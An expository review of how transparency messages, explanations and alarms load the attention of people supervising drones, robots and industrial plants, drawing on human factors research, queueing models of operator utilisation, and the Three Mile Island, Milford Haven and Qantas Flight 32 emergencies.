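# Explanation and status-message overload in operators of autonomous systems under time pressure

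## What operators are told by autonomous systems, and why

Operators supervise drones, robots, automated plants or AI agents but rarely steer them directly. They set goals, watch what happens and step in when something goes wrong. To do this, they need to know what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Giving them this information is called transparency. Reading it takes time and attention, and both run short when events move fast, so designers have to decide how much to show, in what form and when. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have worried about that decision since computers took over much of the work in airliner cockpits in the 1980s.

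An operator might be supervising four drones that are searching a mountain valley for missing hikers. Drone 2 has hovered over the same trees for several minutes, and her screen shows "Drone 2: holding, checking for life signs." This is a status report, a message that gives the current state of the system or its task. A minute later, a tone sounds and a red line appears on the screen, "Drone 4: planned route takes fuel below refuel level." This is an alarm, which requires her to act. The planning software then sends drone 3 to a new search area although drone 1 is nearer, and the screen shows "Drone 1 has no thermal camera." This is an explanation, a message that gives the reason for a decision.

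The scene is invented, but its parts come from the research literature. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, used a hovering rescue robot to show how one line of text can change an operator's response. An operator who thinks the robot is flying home suspects a fault when it hovers, but leaves it alone if told that it is checking for life signs. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, describe a fuel display with a red refuel line and a map that shows why the software passed over the nearest vehicle.

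### Supervisory control, workload and situation awareness

Drone operators do supervisory control, which Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes as a loop in which a person monitors the system's actions, receives feedback and gives commands for what it should do next. One of the main reasons armed forces want autonomous aircraft is to have a single operator run several of them. This saves staff, but the remaining work is still demanding because the vehicles differ in what they can do, plans change as the mission changes, and the need for monitoring grows as the automation takes on more. As a result, according to Bhaskara, operators can lose track of the situation, rely on the system too much, or let their own skills decay.

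Workload is the share of an operator's mental capacity that her current tasks take up, and it depends little on how much she is doing with her hands. Two drones that need new routes at the same moment may take up all of her capacity, even if she presses only a few keys, while four drones on steady search patterns may leave her plenty to spare.

Situation awareness is what she needs that capacity for. In Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, which most of this research takes as its starting point, it has three levels:

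1. Perception: the operator notices the relevant facts. Drone 4's fuel reading is falling.
2. Comprehension: she understands what the facts mean together. The drone is flying into a headwind and burning more than the plan allowed.
3. Projection: she foresees what comes next. The drone will have to turn back before it reaches the last search area.

In Endsley's account, each level of situation awareness builds on the one below. An operator can read every number on the screen correctly and still have poor situation awareness because she has not combined them into an understanding of the situation. Displaying more data therefore does not guarantee more awareness, and combining the data adds to her workload.

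### How surprised pilots led to calls for transparency

The early demands for transparency came from aviation. Billings wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) for NASA when accident rates were flat or falling and automation flew airliners for most of a trip. But a new kind of accident had appeared, in which the automation did what its designers intended but in a mode that did not suit the circumstances. Billings included the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 while landing at Bangalore among these accidents.

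His remedy was a chain of principles. The pilot bears final responsibility for the flight and so must be in command. To command the operation, the pilot must be involved in it, which requires a continuing flow of information about its state and progress. Because automation sometimes fails, the pilot must also be able to monitor it. Monitoring works only if the automation normally behaves predictably, so that departures stand out, and if the pilot knows what it is meant to achieve. These principles already cover almost everything in later writing on transparency.

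Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 crews in the late 1980s and found that about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline (*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, 1993). They asked for specific incidents with the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route, and received 135 replies.

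One crew had programmed a descent, but the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have started down. Air traffic control had earlier told the crew to level off lower than planned, and they had not changed the cruising altitude stored in the computer. By the time they realized this, their airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they did start the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum permitted speed. Another 28 reports concerned modes that changed without a command from the crew, and 54 concerned data that the computer rejected, often because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. When the computer rejected data, the screen showed the message "Invalid Entry", which did not help the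 pilots find the right format.

Fewer than one pilot in six answered the questionnaire, and it asked about surprises, so we cannot tell from the reports how common such incidents were. The reports do describe the kinds of problems that occurred, and Sarter and Woods saw similar difficulties when they watched ten crews in simulator training. They grouped many of these difficulties under three questions that Wiener had often heard in automated cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

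Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots were getting weak feedback. The facts a pilot needed were usually somewhere in the cockpit, but they were scattered over several displays and menu pages and were hard to find and combine in flight. The pilots also had gaps in their understanding of how the modes worked and affected one another. Sarter and Woods therefore recommended better displays and better training. Much of the research that followed focused on displays.

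### The SAT levels

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, turned the demand for better feedback into a scheme for what a display should contain, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). An agent here is any robot or software that pursues goals with some independence. They based SAT on Endsley's theory, and its three levels also correspond closely to Wiener's three questions.

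SAT level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. A typical example is a route on a map. On one prototype control station for unmanned vehicles, a proposed path appears as a dashed line and becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan.

SAT level 2 covers the reasoning behind an action and the constraints that shaped it. Chen and colleagues borrow a design in which the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it can reach the target and its opacity shows how well its equipment fits the task. An operator who sees a large, faint icon next to a smaller, solid one can tell, without any text, that the system passed over the nearest vehicle because its equipment was a worse fit.

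SAT level 3 covers the system's predictions, including the chance of success and the uncertainty of the forecast. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness (2018)*, a later restatement of the model, describes a display for a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Level 3 of the display shows the soldiers the mule's predicted resource use and arrival time.

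The SAT levels need not build on one another as Endsley's do. Chen and colleagues briefly suggest in their report that when time is short, an operator may be able to decide well enough from the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning in between. This implies that the explanation may be the part to drop under time pressure.

They intended transparency to help operators accept the system's proposal when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They did not expect it to raise trust in every case, and they counted lower trust as a success when a display revealed that a system was unreliable.

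The levels overlap more than their definitions suggest. The fuel display is classed as level 2 because fuel constrains planning, but it shows a forecast. The version of the mule's display limited to level 1 included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which looks much like a "why". In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found the same problem in the interfaces that researchers had built to test the model. Information that belonged to one level appeared at another, and different teams displayed different things under the same label. They concluded that it was too early to treat the model as validated. The levels are still useful for describing the content of a message, but they do not show how much of that content an operator can use.

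### Lyons's models

A year before the SAT report, Lyons sorted the same information by subject. He thought earlier work had focused too narrowly on explanations of odd behaviour and on reliability figures, and he proposed four "models" of a robot that an operator should have.

- The intentional model concerns what the robot is for and how it will behave in general. If it can ever override a human command, the operator should know that beforehand, and know when and why it would.
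- The task model covers the robot's present goal, its progress, its errors and its abilities in the conditions at hand. "Checking for life signs" belongs here, and so does a warning that its sensors find life signs less reliably in mountains.
- The analytical model describes how the robot reaches decisions. Suppose it combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to locate an emergency. An operator who knows this, and who hears that the ground sensors have been compromised, can take over more of the navigation herself.
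- The environment model takes in terrain, weather, threats and time limits. A robot that climbs to avoid hostile fire may see less well from the new height, and the operator should discount its reports accordingly.

Lyons added a second set of models, which cover what the system detects about the human. A teamwork model would show who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the system currently has. A human state model would let the system detect that the operator is overloaded or tired and, for instance, offer to take on more work.

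The paper sets out a framework and reports no experiment of its own. Sorting information by subject shows how quickly each kind goes out of date, which the SAT levels do not emphasize. A drone's purpose stays the same throughout a flight, and so, usually, does the way it weighs its sensors, but its position, its progress and the weather change by the minute. Lyons wrote that designers could provide transparency through training and through the interface, and he thought training especially useful for the intentional and analytical models. If an operator learns before the mission that mountains weaken the sensors, the system only needs to report during the mission that drone 2 is now over a ridge.

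### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

Readers from engineering may find the word "transparency" confusing. In remote control, computer networking and mobile communications, a transparent system works so smoothly that the user forgets it is there. In human factors, a transparent system is one the operator can look inside. These meanings require opposite designs. Skraaning and colleagues call the first "seeing-through" transparency and the second "seeing-into" transparency, and they suggest the word "apparency" for the second. Most authors still write "transparency", which has the second meaning here.

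Some automation can reasonably work without informing its operator. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid without telling the driver, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to make it more visible. On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, hidden automation contributed to two crashes. The aircraft's larger engines made it easier for the nose to rise too steeply, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. The designers assumed that MCAS would never need a pilot's attention and gave it no indicator, and Boeing left it out of the crew manual and the conversion training. Faulty sensors activated it on Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and both aircraft crashed after the crews fought a system that they could not see operating. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots what MCAS did only after the first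 crash.

### Attention saved and attention spent

Designers introduce automation largely to save human attention, but transparency takes up some of that attention again. Billings called a version of this the automation paradox. Automation relieves pilots of moment-to-moment control, but each new system adds displays to read and modes to track, so the work becomes less manual and more mental. He cited observations that automation could reduce workload in cruise, when it was already low, and increase it during climb and descent, when it was already high. He left open whether this was inherent in automation or whether engineers just hadn't yet built simple enough interfaces.

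Chen and colleagues accept that a display with more information takes more reading, which should in principle raise workload. They think good graphics can limit the increase, and that software that calculates the likely outcome spares the operator from working it out. Skraaning and colleagues think a designer who tried to show operators everything about an advanced system would almost certainly overload them. Bhaskara found that experiments have not settled how much information is enough.

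Withholding information also creates work for operators. Sarter and Woods point out that when feedback is weak, pilots must remember what the display does not show and work out what the machine is doing. The drone operator who gets no message about drone 2 will spend time wondering why it is hovering. How much she can read depends on the moment, which is why the researcher Christopher Miller later proposed giving operators much of the information outside the mission. On a calm afternoon she can read every explanation the software produces. If a storm front then crosses the valley, all four drones will change their routes within the same minute, each for a reason she might want to check, and she will have more to read while she also has more decisions to make.

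## How messages use up an operator's time and attention

Suppose the storm has reached the valley and the operator is drawing a new search area for drone 1 when a message appears on her screen: "Drone 3 diverting south, wind above limit at ridge." She can read it in about three seconds, but reading is a small part of the time and attention it takes. She first has to notice the message and stop drawing. After reading it, she has to work out what the diversion means for the other drones and decide whether to allow it. Then she has to return to the half-drawn search area and remember what she was doing.

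### One message, step by step

Noticing a message can take longer than reading it. In *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, Kaber timed 48 people as they supervised one simulated drone and watched for readings that had drifted out of their normal range. Each person used one of three versions of a control screen. The first showed only the readings, so participants had to remember the normal ranges or look them up. The second showed the range next to each reading, and the third also put an icon beside any faulty reading. Participants took an average of 9.8 seconds to spot a faulty reading on the second version and 4.1 seconds on the third. They missed 19% of the warnings on the first version, compared with 5% on the third.

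Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* reviews experiments in which people lost time and accuracy when they switched between tasks, and just considering a switch further hurt their performance. If an operator glances at the line about drone 3 and decides that it can wait, their work on the current task has already suffered.

Next the operator has to relate the message to the situation. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of helping one of several robots into choosing the robot, picking up its context, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. They think that picking up context is probably the main limit on how many robots one person can run. The operator must recall where the robot is, what it was doing and, if the robots differ, what this one can do. If software chooses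 the robot for her, she may need longer to pick up the context because she doesn't know why the software chose that robot.

The time operators need to decide ranges from a few seconds to more than a minute. Kaber's participants took 7.8 seconds to rank alarms by urgency when the screen marked priorities in colour, and 17.5 seconds when it gave no priorities. Fixing an alarm took them 3.8 to 6.6 seconds. Replanning takes much longer. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people run four simulated drones on strike missions. They took an average of 81.5 seconds from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution.

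Returning to the interrupted task is the hardest step to time. Cummings and Mitchell tracked cursor movements and clicks, which showed which drone a participant was working on but not when she had reoriented herself. They therefore could not separate reorientation time from the rest of the 81.5 seconds. Sometimes people never return to the task. Cummings recounts that in 1987 air traffic control interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew with a new clearance halfway through a checklist. The crew did not finish the checklist, tried to take off with the wrong flap setting and crashed, and 154 passengers and crew died.

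### The operator as a server in a queue

People can switch quickly between complex problems, but they solve them one at a time, so new problems have to wait. This allows researchers to treat an operator like a clerk at a counter. In queueing theory the clerk is a "server", and the server's utilisation is the fraction of time spent busy. If messages are the operator's only work, then

utilisation = message rate × handling time

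where handling time includes every step from noticing the message to getting back to work.

An operator supervising eight vehicles, each of which sends a report every two minutes, receives four messages per minute. If each message takes her 6 seconds to handle, she is busy for 24 seconds of every minute, and her utilisation is 40%. If the designers add an explanation to every report and handling time rises to 12 seconds, her utilisation rises to 80%, which still seems to leave her some slack.

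The delays grow much faster than the workload. The simplest queueing model assumes that messages arrive at random moments and that handling times vary exponentially, which means that most messages take less than the average and a few take far longer. Under these assumptions,

mean time from arrival to completion = handling time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The formula follows from two observations. A new message waits for those ahead of it, so its mean time to completion, T, is one handling time, S, for itself plus S for each message ahead. The average number ahead is the message rate multiplied by T, because messages accumulate in proportion to how fast they arrive and how long each one stays. Handling the messages ahead therefore takes rate × T × S on average. Rate × S is the utilisation, U, so T = S + U × T, which gives T = S / (1 − U).

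For the eight vehicles, it gives these figures:

| Handling time per message | Utilisation | Mean time to completion | Messages waiting or in hand, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 40% | 10 s | 0.7 |
| 9 s | 60% | 22.5 s | 1.5 |
| 10.5 s | 70% | 35 s | 2.3 |
| 12 s | 80% | 60 s | 4 |
| 13.5 s | 90% | 135 s | 9 |
| 15 s | 100% | no limit | no limit |

Adding the explanation doubles the handling time from 6 to 12 seconds but raises the mean time to completion from 10 to 60 seconds. On average, a message waits 48 of those 60 seconds for the operator to reach it. If handling took 15 seconds per message, she would have to work constantly to keep pace and could never catch up after a slow message, so the queue would grow without limit.

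Messages wait because the intervals between them and the time each one takes are irregular. If a message arrived exactly every 15 seconds and took exactly 12 seconds, no message would ever wait. Vehicles that report on staggered timers come fairly close to this. But when events move fast, messages tend to cluster, because one cause affects many vehicles. If a gust front makes all eight vehicles report at once, the operator finishes the last message after 48 seconds at 6 seconds each, or after 96 seconds at 12 seconds each. The formula assumes that messages arrive independently of one another, so it doesn't cover such bursts.

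The model also leaves out much of what a real operator does. She deals with urgent messages first, which shortens the delay for those and lengthens it for the rest. She skips some messages altogether, and she takes longer to handle each one as she tires over a shift. She also has other work to do, and at 80% utilisation the messages leave her only 12 seconds a minute to look at the map or talk on the radio. The model also assumes that vehicles keep reporting whether or not anyone has answered them. If each vehicle stopped and waited for a reply, the queue could never exceed eight messages, but the vehicles would stand idle.

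Operators also handle waiting tasks less well when they are busy. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that high utilisation was associated with longer waits caused by lapses of attention, on top of ordinary queueing. Their simulation of an operator and her vehicles reproduced the experimental data more accurately when it included this relation. The figures in the table are therefore probably too optimistic for a heavily loaded operator.

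### Fan-out: how many robots one person can handle

Robotics researchers usually start from the vehicles and ask how many of them one person can operate effectively. They call this number fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Then

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

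A drone that can operate unattended for 108 seconds and then needs 12 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 10. While the operator helps one drone, nine others can operate without help.

The eight-vehicle example with explanations has these same figures, since each two-minute cycle consists of 12 seconds of handling and 108 seconds of neglect. Fan-out is exactly 8 with 15 seconds of handling and 105 of neglect, so the formula allows eight vehicles even though the queue grows without limit at that handling time. This is because the formula assumes perfect scheduling, in which each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before.

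Olsen and Goodrich knew that the formula was too simple. A designer could raise neglect time by slowing the robot down, which would be useless if the aim was to reach a target quickly. Interaction time also rises with the number of robots, because the operator has more robots to search through and more to remember.

Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for the operator:

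fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If the drone in the example waits 24 seconds on average before the operator turns to it, its fan-out drops from 10 to 4.

In the experiment, a drone waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy with another one, and 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that it needed help. Waits caused by unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. With all waits included, operators' estimated capacity in the harder sessions fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest drop, 36%, came with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and it was mostly because operators failed to notice that drones needed help.

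Only three people used each version of the software, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the exact seconds matter less than the proportions. Cummings and Mitchell also counted participants as unaware if they did nothing while a drone needed help, though some may have been thinking. The researchers offered the revised formula as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a particular person would manage.

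Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, adapted fan-out into a dynamic model of when an operator becomes overloaded. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, say their new fan-out model is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

### Is there a limit at 70%?

Engineers often say that an operator should not be busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly beyond that point. Lee, Kolling and Lewis trace similar findings back to 1978 in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*. That year, Schmidt treated air traffic controllers as servers in a queue and found that delays climbed steeply between 65% and 75% utilisation. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that performance dropped above 70% utilisation when people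 redirected cruise missiles in flight. A 2010 experiment with drone-planning software found the same effect.

The queue formula alone would produce something like Schmidt's result, even if controllers worked equally well at every level of load. At 65% utilisation a task takes 2.9 times its handling time to complete, and at 75% it takes 4 times. The curve is steep here but smooth, with no threshold at 70%. A real limit at that point would have to come from controllers making worse decisions as they get busier.

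Lee and colleagues gave 28 students a simplified air traffic task, setting the speed of each incoming aircraft to avoid collisions. In a pilot study, people had needed about 16 seconds to deal with five aircraft. Each block of work began with a break of between 7.5 and 30 seconds and ended when the students had been busy for 90% of the block. The chance of an error rose roughly in a straight line, from about 28% when they had been busy for a third of the block to about 36% at the end, with no jump when they had been busy for 70% of it. The effect disappeared after each break, and errors did not build up over the session.

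The experiment's design makes this only weak evidence against a sharp threshold. Lee and colleagues counted utilisation from the start of each block, so students with high figures had also gone longer without a rest, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A new aircraft needing a decision appeared only after the student had dealt with the last one, so no queue could form, and queues are the main reason to expect trouble at high utilisation.

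I would therefore treat 70% as a safety margin for planning. For the eight vehicles, it allows 10.5 seconds per message, which leaves 4.5 seconds for an explanation on top of a 6-second report. The operator's other work has to fit under the same limit, so in practice she has less time than this. Very low utilisation isn't a safe target either, because bored operators also lose track of what is happening.

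### Narrowed attention

Operators sometimes get stuck on one source of information and neglect the others. The queue model doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the operator moves on when she has finished with a message.

Cummings had 42 Navy personnel monitor simulated Tomahawk missiles and redirect them in flight. The participants also received questions in a chat window, such as how many missiles would hit their targets by a given time. The experimenters told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and that the chat was their least important task. Cummings noticed by accident that many of them still answered every question in the chat before they turned to a missile that urgently needed a new target.

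Cummings classed people as fixated if they were still answering a message ten seconds after they learned that a missile needed redirecting. These people had lower overall scores, with a correlation of −0.29. She had not planned this analysis and called it exploratory, and it can't show that the chat caused the poor scores. People who were struggling with the missiles may have turned to the chat because it was easier. But the instructions clearly failed to stop people from attending to the wrong thing, so operators may not simply ignore explanations when they are busy.

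Advice can narrow attention too. In one version of the software that Cummings and Mitchell tested, the screen highlighted future periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended schedule changes to spread out the work. Operators spent so long improving the schedule that they lost track of the current situation, and their drones waited in the queue as long as those of operators who had only a text table. Some of the recommendations also created new conflicts when operators followed them.

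Operators who ignore the software's messages can end up with more work. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested three rates at which software prompted operators to consider a new plan for a group of unmanned vehicles. Rapid replanning could raise workload and worsen the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned frequently on their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

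### Skimming, and advice accepted unread

An operator who falls behind can also save time by reading less. If the woman with eight vehicles stops reading the explanations and looks only at the first line of each message, her handling time drops from 12 seconds back to 6, her utilisation falls from 80% to 40%, and the queue nearly disappears. This would look like an improvement on a record of her busy time, but nobody would be checking the system's reasons any more, which was the purpose of adding the explanations. Low utilisation is therefore poor evidence that an operator is coping, unless someone also checks what she has understood.

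The problem is worse when the system acts unless the operator objects. In the version of the software that gave operators 30 seconds to veto an attack, doing nothing had the same effect as approving it. Suppose that each message in the eight-vehicle example came with a 30-second veto period and that the operator handled messages in order of arrival. Under the queue model's assumptions, the time from a message's arrival to the end of its handling also varies exponentially. If each message took an average of 6 seconds to handle, about 5% of the veto periods would run out before she had finished with the message. Longer messages would give her better reasons for a veto, but if they took an average of 12 seconds, about 61% of the veto periods would run out first.

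Even when an operator has time to answer, she may approve a recommendation without checking it. Cummings and Mitchell mention this tendency, known as automation bias, as one of the drawbacks of giving software more authority. If the advice is usually right, approving it unread is also a sensible way to save time on most days, but the operator only discovers the consequences when the advice is wrong.

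### Why a full screen can hide everything else

Psychologists explain workload in terms of limited attention. Some think attention is a single pool that people can divide among tasks as they like. Others think there are several pools, such as separate ones for seeing and hearing, as the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes. If there is one pool, any explanation takes attention away from everything else. If there are several, an operator can watch a map more easily while listening to an explanation than while reading one. On either theory, a panel of text next to a map is a poor arrangement, because the operator needs her eyes for both.

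Concentrating also conflicts with staying alert. People who are absorbed in a task become less sensitive to events outside it, and people who expect interruptions find it harder to concentrate. Cummings describes this as a basic problem for anyone who supervises a complex system. While an operator spends a few seconds reading why drone 3 turned south, she is less likely to notice that drone 4 is losing height.

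Operators also have to search more when there are more items on the screen. Software can help by pointing them to whatever seems most urgent, but only if it measures urgency well. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard the camera with the most movement, so that in a windstorm the guard sees trees waving in the car park.

It is hard to measure how much a full screen reduces an operator's awareness. Cummings used the questions in her chat window to test how well people understood the situation, and found no difference between high and low workload. She suggested that the questions may not have been sensitive enough, but she also thought that the chat window she used to measure awareness might itself have lowered it for some people.

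Extra information can help operators. People using the version of Kaber's screen with the most help knew the most about the drone and its mission. They answered 95% of questions correctly while they worked, compared with 82% on the barest version, and rated their workload at 37 out of 100 instead of 49. Much of the added information replaced work they would otherwise have had to do. The icon saved them from comparing a reading with its normal range, and another tool calculated distances for them. A sentence explaining why the software passed over drone 1 saves the operator time only if she would otherwise have asked why.

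## Emergencies in which messages overwhelmed the people in charge

In three emergencies, investigators reconstructed what crews did when messages arrived faster than anyone could deal with them: the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, and an engine failure on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010. Cutting the number of messages would have helped only partly, because some messages were misleading or came in an unhelpful order, and some crew members had never learned enough about the system to know what the messages meant.

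### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down eight seconds later, as designed, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling water. A relief valve that had opened to let off pressure should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

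More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and four men had to deal with them. At six seconds each, 100 alarms would keep one person busy for ten minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later told investigators that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it wasn't giving any useful information.

The most damaging decision came about four and a half minutes into the accident. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute to the cooling system, which was losing water through the open valve. Another operator, Edward Frederick, saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and concluded that the system was nearly full. He shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute later the remaining water began to boil, and the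 steam pushed more of it up into the tank, so the level kept rising as the reactor emptied. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps running.

The Commission found fault with the alarms, the instruments and the training. The control room had no way to suppress unimportant alarms. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A light on the panel showed that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and the printer that listed the alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed. Training had taught the operators to keep the system from filling up completely,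 but had not prepared them for a small leak that made the tank look full.

The number of alarms probably had little to do with the decision to cut the water. Frederick read the right gauge correctly but misunderstood what it meant. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant, which had the same make of reactor, had also interfered with the emergency pumps while a relief valve was stuck open, apparently because they too relied on the rising water level. Their mistake did no serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the leak stopped after about 20 minutes. Engineers wrote warnings about the incident, but nobody told other plants what operators should do.

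The alarms may have mattered more over the next two hours, when the operators had several clues to the leak but failed to put them together. At 4:11, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. Nine minutes later, instruments showed an unusually high count of neutrons in the core, a sign that steam was displacing the water. Meanwhile, the operators had discovered that two valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the valves' warning lights. The closed valves had no significant effect on the outcome, but they distracted the operators from the leak.

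### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators tried to keep one of the units running. Its pumps kept feeding flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe there broke. About five hours after the storm, the escaping vapour exploded and injured 26 people.

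The two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds to notice an alarm, read it and decide what to do.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated the accident. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists excessive alarms as one of several causes because they made the operators' response less effective. The screens also gave no overview of the process. Maintenance of the plant and its instruments was inadequate, the company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and the operators kept the unit running when they should have shut it down.

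The false valve reading and the missing overview affected the operators' decisions for hours before the final burst of alarms. The operators could not tell from the valve reading alone that it was wrong. They could have worked it out by comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it, if the figures had been in one place. Once alarms were arriving every 2.4 seconds, they had little chance of making that comparison. They had already missed earlier opportunities to prevent the explosion because of the poor displays, and they probably missed the last one because of the flood of alarms.

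### How many alarms make a flood

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in refineries, chemical plants and similar industries, sets the threshold at more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. Analysts commonly treat the flood as over when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. At Milford Haven, there were about 125 alarms per operator in 10 minutes, more than twelve times the threshold.

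EEMUA 191, a guide that a British association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999, sets separate limits for normal running and for the minutes after something goes wrong:

| Situation | Alarms per operator | Judgement in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, long-term average | fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | very likely acceptable |
| | 1 in 5 minutes | manageable |
| | 1 in 2 minutes | likely to be too demanding |
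| | more than 1 a minute | very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | fewer than 10 | should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | hard to cope with |
| | more than 100 | excessive, and operators are likely to stop using the alarm system |

Faust's wish to throw away the alarm panel fits the last row well. ISA-18.2 gives similar figures for normal operation. It lists about one alarm per 10 minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage, and it recommends that alarm floods take up less than 1% of the time.

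These limits are well below the four status reports a minute that kept the drone operator busy only 40% of the time, because an alarm, as both documents define it, requires a response. The operator has to find the cause, act on it and check that the action worked, while running the rest of the plant. If this takes one minute per alarm, 10 alarms in 10 minutes will fill all of her time. A status report that she can read and forget takes much less work, so a designer can't use the alarm limits directly as limits on status reports. But a report that makes her stop and decide whether to intervene takes about as much work as an alarm, even if the designer calls it a status report.

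The limits also come largely from industrial experience and judgement. They help identify a bad alarm system, but an operator who receives nine alarms in 10 minutes is not necessarily safe. Nine alarms with unrelated causes may be harder to handle than thirty that all follow from one pump failure she has already recognised.

### Why one fault sets off many messages

Most alarm systems compare each reading with its own limit. When one fault pushes many readings past their limits, each sets off an alarm, and the operator has to work out that the alarms have a common cause. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed an extreme example, Qantas Flight 32, in its *QantasA380 Accident Report*.

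An Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments went through the left wing and the belly and damaged about 650 wires. The aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, which displays faults and the steps for handling them, first showed an overheated turbine. Messages about hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes, fuel, landing gear and air supply soon followed. Nearly all the warnings reset after about 20 seconds and came back half a minute later.

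Some of the messages came from failures that spread from one system to the next. The fragments had cut the power lines from two generators. Normally, the electrical system would have supplied the second generator's circuit from a neighbouring one, but a control unit detected leftover current, treated the generator as still working and kept the circuit isolated. A unit on that circuit that supplied a speed signal also lost power, and the signal froze at "higher than 50 knots", so after landing the electrical system behaved as if the aircraft were still flying and drew on only one backup generator. When the crew shut down the engines, all but one of the cockpit screens went blank and only one radio still worked. At the time, fuel was leaking from the wing and the brakes on one side had reached 900°C.

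Other messages appeared because the fragments had cut the wires to sensors. The A380 has two hydraulic systems, Green and Yellow. The crew saw the indicated fluid level in the Green system falling, and ECAM displayed an instruction to shut the system down by disconnecting its pumps. Investigators later found that the system had lost no fluid, and that the damaged wiring had prevented its level and pressure from being monitored. When the Green system lost pressure, about ten minutes after the engine failure, the crew also lost the use of the outermost ailerons and several other control surfaces on the wings. Messages like these can mislead a crew who can't tell a failed sensor from a failed system, although Airbus told the ATSB that every message was valid because it reflected an actual condition of the aircraft.

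Some messages were repeats. One fuel procedure required the crew to reset the fuel management computer, which brought back procedures they had already completed. An advisory about low oil in the destroyed engine also kept returning.

### How the Qantas crew coped

ECAM ranked its messages, which spared the crew one problem that the operators at Three Mile Island had faced. It displayed the procedure for the most serious fault first, interrupted that procedure if a more serious fault occurred, and held back some less important messages during critical phases such as take-off. But messages at the end of the queue stayed hidden until the crew had worked through those ahead, so the crew could not see how many more were coming.

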